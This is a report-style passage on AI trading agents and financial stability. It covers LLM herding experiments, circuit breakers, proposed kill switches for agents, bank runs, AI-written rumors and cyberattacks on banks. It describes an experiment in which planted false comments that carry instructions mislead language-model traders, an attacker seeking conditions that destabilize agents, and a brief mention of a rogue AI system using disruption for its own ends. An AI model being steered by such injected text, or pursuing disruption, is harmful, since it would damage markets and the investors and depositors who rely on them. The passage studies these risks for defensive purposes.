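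In the simplest version, traders should always follow their own signals, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. Suppose the first two traders buy, which suggests that both saw white. The chance that the asset is worth 100 is then 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, so the price is about 84. A third trader who sees blue should lower that chance to 70%, value the asset at 70, and sell. A trader who herds would ignore the blue signal and buy.

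The models followed their own signals in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. They ignored their signals, making the same trade whatever the signal was, in at most 9% of cases, while the professionals did so in about 20%. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. After Hansen and Lee told them how to maximize profit, the models ignored their signals more often where that was profitable, but were still reluctant to follow the crowd.

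The models relied on more than calculation, though. When red stood for good news and green for bad, very few of the models' decisions were rational. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may play differently.

Other laboratory markets have given mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models usually kept prices near an asset's true value in a game where people tend to create bubbles. The models also ended up with more similar portfolios than people did. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders had strong human-like biases, which researchers could partly correct by changing the traders' instructions.

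### When each result should hold

Hansen and Lee's result is consistent with Wang and Saxena's. In the Federal Reserve game, each trader had different information, and herding meant copying other people instead of using it. Wang and Saxena's agents all saw the same headline and had nothing else to go on, so they could act alike without copying anyone. Trusting its own information therefore keeps a model from herding in the first experiment but is dangerous in the second, because the other agents are reacting to the same headline.

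Ross and colleagues tested what happens when the shared information is right and when it is wrong. Their simulated market contained language-model traders and noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90, and the models received an imprecise estimate of that value. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all of them were, the average error was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

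The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. If the asset was really worth $120 and the price was $100, an agent that believed the comments would value it at $96 or less and sell. When language models were the only traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in that test, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. With ordinary mixed commentary, all the models did so every time.

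This was a severe test because the false comments never stopped, they included instructions to use the lower estimate, and no trader had reason to doubt them. In a real market, investors with better information would buy, as the value traders did in Wang and Saxena's simulation. The experiment is most relevant to a share that few people follow closely, or to a claim that nobody can check for several hours.

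Language-model traders should therefore steady a market when their information is varied or accurate, and destabilize it when they all receive the same false report and can sell faster than better-informed investors can buy. An attacker would look for the conditions that destabilize the market. Good results in ordinary trading offer little reassurance that the market would stay stable under those conditions, because the same strong response to shared information produces both the good results and the instability.

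### How much trading AI agents do

Robinhood, an American broker used mainly by small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents on May 27, 2026 (Robinhood 2026). Agents can trade the money in a dedicated account without a person approving each order. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. Wang and Saxena put the number at more than 150,000 by September. Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*.

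The agents' accounts are small. Robinhood said on its October earnings call that they held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese translation, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 per account, and about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion the company held for its customers.

Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times deeper than their basic one, would be only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each simulated agent had $30,000 in a single share, so 1,500 of them would have $45 million, or about 18% of all the money in those accounts. Real customers also spread their money over many shares. For now, these agents could disturb a small company's shares but not the whole market. Large firms have more money, but the Bank of England's October survey showed that few of them let agents trade. These figures exclude people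 who ask a chatbot what to do and then place the order themselves, although their decisions may be just as alike.

In April 2026, the Bank of England told Parliament that it would test for herding that could make sell-offs worse, as Bruce reported for Reuters. Its Financial Policy Committee had said that month that firms were not yet using AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

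In June, the Bank joined Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, in a simulation described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Language models will act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to learn what makes the models' decisions similar, whether that similarity amplifies stress, and what could prevent it. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents' goals should include public objectives such as stability.

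The comparison with fixed rules could fill a gap in the evidence, because neither Wang and Saxena nor Ross and colleagues tested how people or simpler programs would have traded on the same false news. Their simulations therefore can't show how much worse language models are at handling it. The false Emulex release and 2013 tweet misled people and older programs with no language models involved.

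## Trading halts, cancelled trades and kill switches

A fake headline moves prices only until somebody refutes it, and much of the price fall from a rushed sale lasts only until enough buyers arrive. Exchanges can halt trading to allow time for either to happen, and they can cancel some of the trades afterwards. These measures cost no public money, but some investors lose money because of them.

### Stopping the whole market

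A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. The United States adopted its first market-wide circuit breaker after October 19, 1987, when the Dow lost 508 points, or 22.6% (IEX, *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*). Under the 1988 rules, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400.

At the time, those were falls of about 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same point drops became smaller in percentage terms, and by 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5%, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The SEC approved higher thresholds, but the first halt, in October 1997, still came after a drop of 4.5%. When trading resumed half an hour later, prices fell to the next threshold. The SEC then switched to percentage thresholds, starting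 at 10%.

In the flash crash of May 2010, the market fell about 9%, less than the 10% needed to halt trading. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because that threshold didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. and the steepest part of the crash began at 2:41.

The present rules date from 2012 and are based on how far the S&P 500 falls from its previous close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

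No fall reached 7% until March 2020, when four did in ten days as the pandemic spread. The starting times and closing levels below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), and the daily lows come from the SEC.

| Day in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
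| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, but it is less clear whether the halts calmed investors. The working group of exchanges, advised by trading firms including Jane Street, concluded that they did, because quoted prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC found that evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually vary most, so prices might have steadied anyway. The SEC made the rules permanent, partly because the halts did not seem to have done any harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that shares were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but also that investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

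A halt gives potential buyers time to find out whether there is bad news behind a fall. That helps most after an error or a hoax. In March 2020 the bad news was real, and the S&P 500 fell further after all four market-wide halts. But most hoaxes move prices too little to trigger a market-wide halt. The false tweet about the White House in 2013 lowered the S&P 500 by only about 1%.

### Price bands for single shares

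After 2010, American regulators added a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which stops an individual share from trading too far above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others. The limit for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a 5% band had applied to the order book in the first example, with a reference price of $100. The fund that wanted to sell 700 shares could have sold 600, at $100, $99 and $97, but not the last 100 at $94, because the lower limit would have been $95. If it had offered those 100 shares at $95 and nobody had bought them within 15 seconds, trading in the share would have stopped for five minutes, giving investors who thought the share was worth $100 time to notice the offer.

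The bands prevent the most absurd prices. In 2010, Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes. With a 5% band, they couldn't have traded below about $38 until the reference price had dropped. But many pauses at once can also cause confusion. On August 24, 2015, the many halts in exchange-traded products left arbitrageurs with even less information about what those products were worth.

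### Canceling trades and closing exchanges

An exchange can cancel a trade as clearly erroneous if the price was obviously wrong. On the evening of May 6, 2010, exchanges canceled trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. An investor who had sold Accenture at one cent got the shares back, but one who had sold at half the 2:40 price did not.

Cancelling trades can hurt the buyers who stopped a fall. Suppose a share drops from $40 to $15. A trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 and resells them a minute later at $39, for a gain of $24,000. The exchange then cancels the purchase, which was made at 62.5% below the starting price, but not the resale. The trader has now sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own. If it has to buy them at $39.50, it loses $500. Anyone who expects this has a good reason not to buy in a crash, and market makers worried about cancellations in 2010.

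Exchanges may also differ on whether to cancel trades. Some options and futures kept trading briefly after the March 2020 halts began. The options exchanges canceled about 5,000 of these trades, while the CME let roughly 4,400 contracts stand, according to the MWCB Working Group. A trader who had used options and futures to offset each other could have been left with only the futures.

The most drastic option is to close an exchange for days. Hong Kong did this after the crash of October 1987, and its main index fell by about a third on the day trading resumed. American stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which had damaged communications in lower Manhattan. Closing an exchange gives engineers time to repair its systems, which could be essential after a cyberattack. It doesn't make investors any more willing to own shares, and it prevents people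 who need cash from selling. (Closing the building is a different matter. The New York Stock Exchange shut its trading floor in March 2020 and continued electronically.)

### Where selling can continue

Currencies trade mostly between banks and other dealers around the world, so no single exchange can halt trading in them. Many bonds trade similarly, and cryptocurrency exchanges run day and night without a shared halt. Even for American shares, the price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by Optiver, a firm that trades with its own money, says the coordinated halts don't cover trading before the opening either.

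A halt in one market can push selling into another. S&P 500 futures fell to their overnight limit, then 5%, before the stock market opened on March 9, 12 and 16, 2020. Traders who wanted to sell at lower prices could still use SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Its price before the opening varied by 8 to 10% on those mornings, compared with less than 1% on an average morning in January. On March 16, so many people wanted to sell that the 7% halt began a second after the opening, before most large companies' shares had opened on their main exchange.

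The CME later raised the overnight limit to 7%. After a market-wide halt, it now reopens the futures five minutes before shares, so that investors have a price to guide them. The lack of a futures price can disrupt other markets, as in the sterling crash of 2016, when some currency dealers stopped quoting after the CME paused sterling futures.

### When a halt makes people sell sooner

Investors may hurry to sell before a halt begins, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect and usually cite China as the example. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day.

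The index fell 5% on January 4, the first trading day under the rule. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed for the day at 1:33, with only about six minutes of trading in between. On January 7, the first halt began 12 minutes after the market opened. When trading resumed, the index's loss reached 7% within one minute, DW reported. The regulator suspended the rule that night, and the main Shanghai index rose 2% the next day.

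The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, so an investor who saw the market down 5% knew that a slightly larger fall would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. People who needed cash, or who feared a margin call, had to sell at once even if they thought shares were cheap. Each sale brought the closure nearer and gave other investors the same reason to hurry. In the United States, the index has to fall 6 points beyond the first threshold to trigger a second halt, and 13 points beyond it to end trading for the day.

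The rule was probably not the only cause of the slump. A spokesman for the regulator said it was not the main one, though its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was ending. It also reports that the same thresholds would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer, which suggests they were too low for such a volatile market.

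Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets*, looked for the effect in more than 30 million observations of trading in individual Chinese shares. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached each threshold, and more so before the all-day halt than before the 15-minute one. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, developed a model with the same result and found supporting evidence in American futures from 2013 to 2020. Prices became more volatile, and sharp falls more likely, as the market approached a threshold. But frightening news could produce the same pattern, because it brings the market closer to the threshold and makes prices more volatile.

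Other studies found no magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a paper from the trade association for exchanges, found that American traders also held back just before the halts of March 2020.

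The length of the halt may explain much of the disagreement. A delay of a few minutes is a nuisance, but having to wait until the next day to sell can ruin someone with debts to pay. The strongest evidence for the effect comes from China's all-day halt, while Clapham's evidence against it comes from brief interruptions.

Hui Chen, an economist who worked on the American study, told MIT Sloan that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of it in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, concludes that a halt based on volatility would weaken the magnet effect.

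Published thresholds can also help manipulators. Individual Chinese shares have daily price limits, and VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes speculators who push a share up to its limit and sell it the next day.

### Why the pause missed the fake headline

A crash can also happen without triggering a pause. Wang and Saxena added a simplified version of the American price bands to their simulated market and repeated the fake-headline test 300 times, with 200 or 400 agents. Trading never paused, because the reference price fell along with the market price.

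Suppose a share has traded at $100 for some time and then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes. Its average price over the last five minutes is $96.80, because it spent one minute at $100 and four minutes averaging $96. The lower limit is 5% below that, or $91.96, so the share is still just inside the band. If the same fall had taken one minute, the limit would have been about $94 and the share would have hit it on the way down. The simulated agents took about four minutes because each one reached its decision at a different time.

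The bands made the crash slightly shallower. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2% on average instead of 9.6%. On a real exchange, the reference price moves only when the average has changed by at least 1%, so it would lag a little and a pause would be more likely. But a share as thinly traded as the simulated one would probably have a 10% band, which would make a pause much less likely.

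In the simulation's larger, faster sale, trading paused about twice per run. The pauses reduced the price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% fall without agents.

Two limits on the agents themselves worked better. The first blocked their new orders for ten minutes if the price fell within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. In a calm market, that threshold is well under 1%, so the freeze began after the first few sales. The second stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. Both took effect without waiting for a language model to reach a decision. With both in place, the price fell by an average of 1.1% after the headline, and the agents no longer worsened the effect of the larger sale.

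If an exchange paused a share for everyone after such a small movement, it would constantly interrupt ordinary trading. Even in a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. But it stopped only the agents, so the value traders could keep buying and bring the price back.

Regulators already require similar limits for older trading programs. An SEC rule makes brokers block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and the European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Such a kill switch could have prevented much of Knight Capital's loss in 2012, although the firm would still have had to sell whatever it had bought before using the switch.

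### Proposals for AI traders

In a speech on June 30, 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need an emergency control, such as a kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models caused a crash. She raised this as a research question, not a draft rule. Seers, reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a possible change of approach for the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In January, a parliamentary committee had criticized the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*.

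Breeden also raised "enhanced recovery", which is meant for cyberattacks and other breakdowns at banks. One bank might take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian program from 2022 that kept banking services available during power cuts. Important firms might need a completely separate backup system, or the ability to rebuild their main systems quickly from nothing. These measures would help customers reach their money after an attack on a bank's computers but do nothing about a fall in share prices.

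In the United States, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June 2026 about AI agents at brokers, including whether the agents herd or make correlated decisions. In October the CFTC held a public forum on whether and how its rules apply to trading by autonomous agents, according to a preview by EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). By early December, there was no sign that British or American regulators had adopted a trading halt or kill switch specifically for AI agents.

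### Who would pull the switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that proposals for AI kill switches in general don't make clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. All three questions are hard to answer in a financial market.

A broker can stop its own customers' agents within a fraction of a second, but it can't see what agents at other brokers are doing. An exchange sees every order sent to it, but may not know which ones came from a language model. A regulator could order a stop across several markets, but people react slowly. During the March 2020 halts, the CME stopped its futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call, which took about a minute even though everyone was already on the line. Prices can fall sharply in less time than that, as they did in 2010, when the E-mini lost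 1.7% in 15 seconds.

A market-wide switch would therefore have to be automatic, and it would need a signal that distinguishes a malfunction from ordinary selling. Price alone can't provide that signal, because 400 agents selling in response to a real accounting investigation send the same orders as 400 agents selling in response to an invented one. Investigators could run copies of the agents afterwards to find out what they were responding to, but this would take far too long during a crash.

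The simulation suggests that a mistaken freeze may not be very costly. Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news that lowered the asset's value by 8%. Without limits, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the limits, the price ended almost exactly at the new value. But this result again depends on the simulation's well-informed value traders. In a real market, the price might keep falling while a frozen investor is unable to sell.

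A switch that stopped every AI agent could also remove buyers. Gemini's agents often bought after a fall, and if AI systems become important market makers, shutting them off would reduce liquidity, as the withdrawal of market makers did in 2010. A hostile state that wanted disorder might also trigger the switch itself, by imitating a malfunction or breaking into the control system, and so stop trading without having to crash prices. Limits that each broker applies to its own agents are less vulnerable, because one mistake or break-in would not stop the whole market.

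## Bank runs and attacks on banks

An exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes while investors find out whether bad news is true. A bank can't easily pause withdrawals in the same way, because refusing to pay depositors, even briefly, confirms the fear that made them ask for their money.

A bank run also lacks the bargain hunters who end most flash crashes by buying shares that have become cheap. Deposits don't get cheaper in a run, because the bank pays a full dollar for every dollar deposited until it can't pay at all, so nobody gains a reason to put money in. Once a bank has closed, it seldom reopens, even if the fear turns out to be unfounded.

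### One bank, two stable outcomes

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained bank runs in 1983 with a model that later won them a share of a Nobel Prize. In a simplified version, a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each. It has $20 in cash and has lent out the other $80. Borrowers will eventually repay $96, including interest, but if the bank has to sell the loans today, it will get only $40 for them. It can therefore pay at most 60 depositors today.

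Twenty of the depositors need their money now. The other 80 can wait, and will share whatever the remaining loans repay.

| People who withdraw today | Loans the bank must sell | Later repayments on the rest | Amount for each person who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | $96 | $1.20 |
| 30 | $20 | $72 | $1.03 |
| 40 | $40 | $48 | $0.80 |
| 50 | $60 | $24 | $0.48 |
| 60 | $80 | $0 | $0 |

If depositors expect only those 20 people to withdraw, the other 80 do best by waiting, since they will get $1.20 instead of $1. This outcome is stable because nobody gains by acting differently. But if depositors expect everyone to withdraw, each of them should hurry to the bank too, because somebody in line has a 60% chance of getting $1, while somebody who stays home gets nothing. That outcome is equally stable, although the bank has the same loans and borrowers in both cases.

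The tipping point is 32 withdrawals, which leaves just under $1 for each person who waits. A rumor therefore only has to convince depositors that 12 of the 80 patient ones will withdraw. Even someone who knows the rumor is false is better off withdrawing if they expect 12 others to believe it. Unlike a false report about a company, which loses its force when somebody refutes it, a false report that a bank can't pay may come true before anyone can refute it.

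The bad outcome depends on the low price of the loans. If the bank could sell them today for $80, it could pay everyone and nobody would need to hurry. Deposit insurance also removes the reason to hurry, at least for people whose deposits it fully covers.

The model can't predict when a run will start, because both outcomes are always possible. In a 2005 model by Ady Pauzner and Itay Goldstein, whether a run happens depends on the bank's condition. Depositors have slightly different information about the bank, and they run if its prospects fall below a certain level. Some of the banks that fail in this model would have survived if depositors had stayed, but strong banks don't suffer runs. An attacker with a rumor could therefore bring down any bank in the first model but only a fairly weak one in the second.

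### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

The fastest large bank run on record before the spread of AI agents happened at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors. The main figures come from the *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) by the California DFPI, the regulator that closed the bank, and the times of the tweets come from Cookson and Schiller's *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

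| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 8, after the stock market closed | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Silvergate, another Californian bank, announces that it will close. |
| March 9, about 9:00 a.m. | Tweets that mention the bank's stock ticker, SIVB, increase sharply. |
| March 9, about 11:30 a.m. | Tweets that mention the bank by name follow. |
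| March 9, over eight hours | Depositors ask for $42 billion. |
| March 9, close of business | The bank's cash balance is about minus $958 million. |
| March 10 | Requests for another $100 billion are waiting. The regulator closes the bank. |

The order of the tweets suggests that investors, who refer to companies by their tickers, were talking about the bank before the wider public was. It was then 6:00 a.m. in California, where the bank was based.

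Silicon Valley Bank's depositors asked for an average of $5.25 billion an hour. Government Technology reported that the bank had enough cash and easily sold assets to cover withdrawals of $16 billion in a day. At that hourly rate, the money would have run out in about three hours. Washington Mutual's depositors took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion before that bank failed in 2008. The withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9 and the requests for March 10 together came to about 86% of its $166 billion in deposits.

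The bank tried to raise cash by borrowing against its other assets. Regulators helped it try to transfer collateral from several places, but it still couldn't make the payments it owed through the Federal Reserve. Besides the expense of selling loans quickly, which Diamond and Dybvig's model describes, the bank ran out of time to raise the cash.

Silicon Valley Bank's customers made it unusually vulnerable to a run. Insurance covered up to $250,000 per depositor, and over 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Many depositors were companies that shared investors, who could warn them all at once. The government protected the uninsured deposits after the bank closed, but depositors could not count on that on March 9.

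### What social media contributed

California's review of the failure, published with the *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* (2023), concluded that social media and digital banking both made the run larger and faster. Their effects are hard to separate, and it is also hard to show that tweets caused withdrawals, because people tweet about runs already under way.

Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, partly got around this by measuring how much people had discussed each American bank on Twitter before the run. Banks that had been discussed a lot lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run. They also lost more deposits that quarter if they had the usual weaknesses that make runs likely. In hourly data, heavy Twitter attention to a bank over the previous four hours predicted a fall in its share price.

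The February tweets are better evidence than a count of tweets on the day of the run, because a run in March can't have caused them. But the banks that people tweet about may also have customers who are quicker to move their money. The economists found that other characteristics they could measure didn't explain the result, though ones they couldn't measure still might. The hourly results are also for share prices, not withdrawals.

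Their most surprising finding is that attention made matters worse, especially when many people shared the tweets, but negative tweets did not. This makes sense in Diamond and Dybvig's model, where a depositor cares mostly about what the others will do. Even a widely shared tweet that calls the bank safe shows depositors that others are wondering whether it is. If so, an attacker may not need a convincing lie, and a bank that publicly denies a rumor risks spreading it.

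### Real losses and panic

The inspector general's figures make it hard to accept the claim, in the order closing Silicon Valley Bank, that the bank had been in sound financial condition before March 9. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. As the Federal Reserve raised its rate from 0.25% to 4.5% in 2022, the bonds lost value, and the bank made things worse by removing its protection against rising rates. By the end of the year, the bonds it planned to hold until repayment were worth $15.2 billion less than their value in its accounts. Its capital was $15.5 billion, so recognizing that loss would have left it with about $0.3 billion.

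Accounting rules allowed the bank to leave the loss out of its capital because it would get all its money back if it held the bonds to maturity. It could hold them that long only if depositors stayed for years and accepted low interest, so the bank's soundness depended partly on what they did.

The failure itself seems to have caused further losses. In May 2023 the agency that insures American deposits estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $16.1 billion. Shareholders also lost their $15.5 billion, so the bank's assets were expected to bring in roughly $30 billion less than their value in the accounts. The bond losses from 2022 would explain about half of that gap. Much of the rest probably came from selling the failed bank's loans in a hurry, though some loans may already have been worth less than the accounts showed.

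Panic did determine the timing. The bond losses had been in the notes to the bank's published accounts for months, and most depositors stayed until March 9. But panic might not have brought down a bank with small losses. Cookson and Schiller found that the other banks the tweets destabilized also had weak balance sheets. That is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker can also use published accounts to choose a weak bank.

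### Rumors written by AI

In February 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of how attackers could use AI to start a bank run. For example, an attacker could use paid advertisements to spread fake news stories saying that customers' money was not safe, or memes that seemed to joke about a bank's security, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

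The researchers polled 500 people in Britain about AI-generated content of this kind. After seeing it, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, Tech Monitor reported. From these answers, the researchers projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to move their money, and that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

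The projection assumes that about two-thirds of people who said they were likely to act would do so. If the £10 pays for the same 1,000 advertisements, each person would move about £2,500.

People can say in a second that they would move their money, but actually moving it may mean opening another account and changing several regular payments. Survey respondents also read what they are shown, while most people scroll past advertisements. Real depositors might see the bank's denial or ask a friend before moving their money. A larger sample would not fix any of these problems.

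Suppose that only 4 in 1,000 viewers moved their money, about a hundredth of the projected number. The same £10 would then move £10,000, which is still very cheap. But moving £1 billion at £2,500 each would take 400,000 people and therefore 100 million views, more than the population of Britain. The number of customers would limit the attack long before its cost did. Deposit insurance would also fully cover someone with £2,500, whereas most of the money in Silicon Valley Bank was uninsured. A few messages to the finance directors of large companies would be a more serious threat, but the poll provides no evidence about how finance directors would react.

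These figures also don't show how much AI adds, because a person could write the same stories more slowly. *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the study as a hazard because no run had occurred.

Rumors spread without AI caused a bank run in Bulgaria in June 2014. Anonymous messages warned that banks were in trouble, and depositors withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) from First Investment Bank in a day. The central bank called it an organized attack. First Investment Bank survived with government support. Another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed a week earlier, so people had good reason to take the messages seriously.

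AI could also speed up a run without anybody spreading rumors. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, considered AI agents that manage people's money. Even if every agent does what its owner wants, the agents may react alike to the same news and move deposits faster, leaving banks and authorities less time to respond. Many depositors now leave their money in the bank during a scare because they are busy, asleep or not following financial news. An agent that checks the news every minute would remove that protection. Some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

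### A bank that cannot send payments

An attacker could also disable a bank's computers instead of targeting its depositors. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, estimated how far the damage would spread if a large American bank could receive payments but not send any for a day.

Suppose Bank A and Bank B normally send each other $10 billion a day. If an attack stops A from sending payments, B still pays out its $10 billion but receives nothing from A. B ends the day $10 billion short, although nobody attacked it, and the money sits in A's account, where no one can use it. Some economists call a bank in A's position a "liquidity black hole". Something similar happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

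The economists repeated this calculation with 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve system that American banks use to make large payments to each other. They disabled each of the five most active banks in turn and counted another bank as impaired if its cash at the end of the day was well below its usual level. On average, an attack impaired 6% of institutions, but these were mostly large and held 38% of the assets of all banks other than the one attacked. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), gives the share of assets as 31%.

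Neither percentage is the share of payments that would fail. The five banks together sent nearly half of all payments by value, so disabling one would directly stop roughly a tenth of the total. Other banks might then hold back payments to protect their own cash. In the 2020 version, the payments they held back approached a day's worth of American economic output. Fedwire handled about $2.8 trillion a day, so this would add only about 2 or 3% of a normal day's payments to those stopped directly.

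Several things could make an attack worse.

- **Timing.** Attacking on the worst days of the year for the whole system increased the damage by about 11%. Choosing the worst date for a particular bank added another 38%.
- **Duration.** If the attack continued, the average shortage of cash across the system rose from $122 billion after one day to about $1 trillion after five.
- **A shared supplier.** Disabling all the customers of a supplier that served several large and medium-sized banks impaired an average of 60% of banks by assets.

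These simulations leave out most of what people would do to limit the damage. In them, other banks kept paying the disabled bank all day, and the Federal Reserve did nothing. An impaired bank was short of cash but not necessarily insolvent, so a central bank could lend it the missing money. The estimates are more useful for showing how quickly help would have to arrive than for predicting how many banks would fail.

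An attack on a bank's computers could delay a run on that bank if it stopped all withdrawals, because there would be no advantage in being first in line. But customers might withdraw from other banks because they wouldn't know which ones the attackers had reached.

### How AI changes the risk of an attack

In May 2026, the Bank of England, the British Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority said that the most advanced AI models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries. In August, he told finance ministers from the G20 group of large economies that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most concerning risk to financial stability, according to *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc,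 2026).

In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said it expected open-weight models to help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, including weaknesses that many banks and suppliers share. Anyone can download and run these models, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of models that companies keep on their own computers. One shared flaw could disrupt several banks at once, as accidental failures at Google Cloud and Microsoft recently did. For this reason, the Treasury brought five more technology suppliers under financial regulators' oversight on November 17.

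The same models help defenders find and repair weaknesses first. But repairs are also risky, as Bailey explained in July to the chair of a parliamentary committee in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026). Anthropic had used one of its models to find 23,019 possible flaws in publicly available software, and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers by the time of a July summary by the banking trade association UK Finance (2026). Banks and suppliers will have to install far more updates, with less time to test each one. A faulty update, like the one that began the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, can stop a bank from working just as an attack can.

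A bank's own AI agents could also cause damage. In October 2026, American regulators were asking banks whether they could monitor, control and shut down agents that behaved unexpectedly, according to International Business Times' *Could Rogue AI Threaten The Global Banking System?* (2026). The Bank of England's committee said that, as of November, few institutions appeared to use AI agents for critical functions.

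Most attackers don't want to destroy a bank. Eisenbach and colleagues cite figures for 2020 in which financially motivated criminals carried out 67% of malicious data breaches with a known source. States and political activists carried out the rest in equal shares. A thief usually needs the bank to keep working, much as Sarao needed the market to work the next day. A hostile state may not need that, and neither would an AI system that had some use for the disruption itself.

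### Why damaged records are harder to repair

If an exchange closes for a day, investors can't trade until the next morning, but everyone still knows who owns what. If an attacker secretly alters a bank's records, the bank no longer knows how much it owes to whom.

Suppose a customer has $3,000 in an account, but an attacker changes the balance to $5,000. The customer sends $5,000 to a landlord at another bank, and the landlord spends it. Restoring the correct balance would leave the account $2,000 overdrawn. The bank can't simply reverse the payment, because payments through systems such as Fedwire are final, so it would have to recover the money from a customer who may have done nothing wrong. Errors are much easier to undo on an exchange, which can cancel obviously mistaken trades the same evening.

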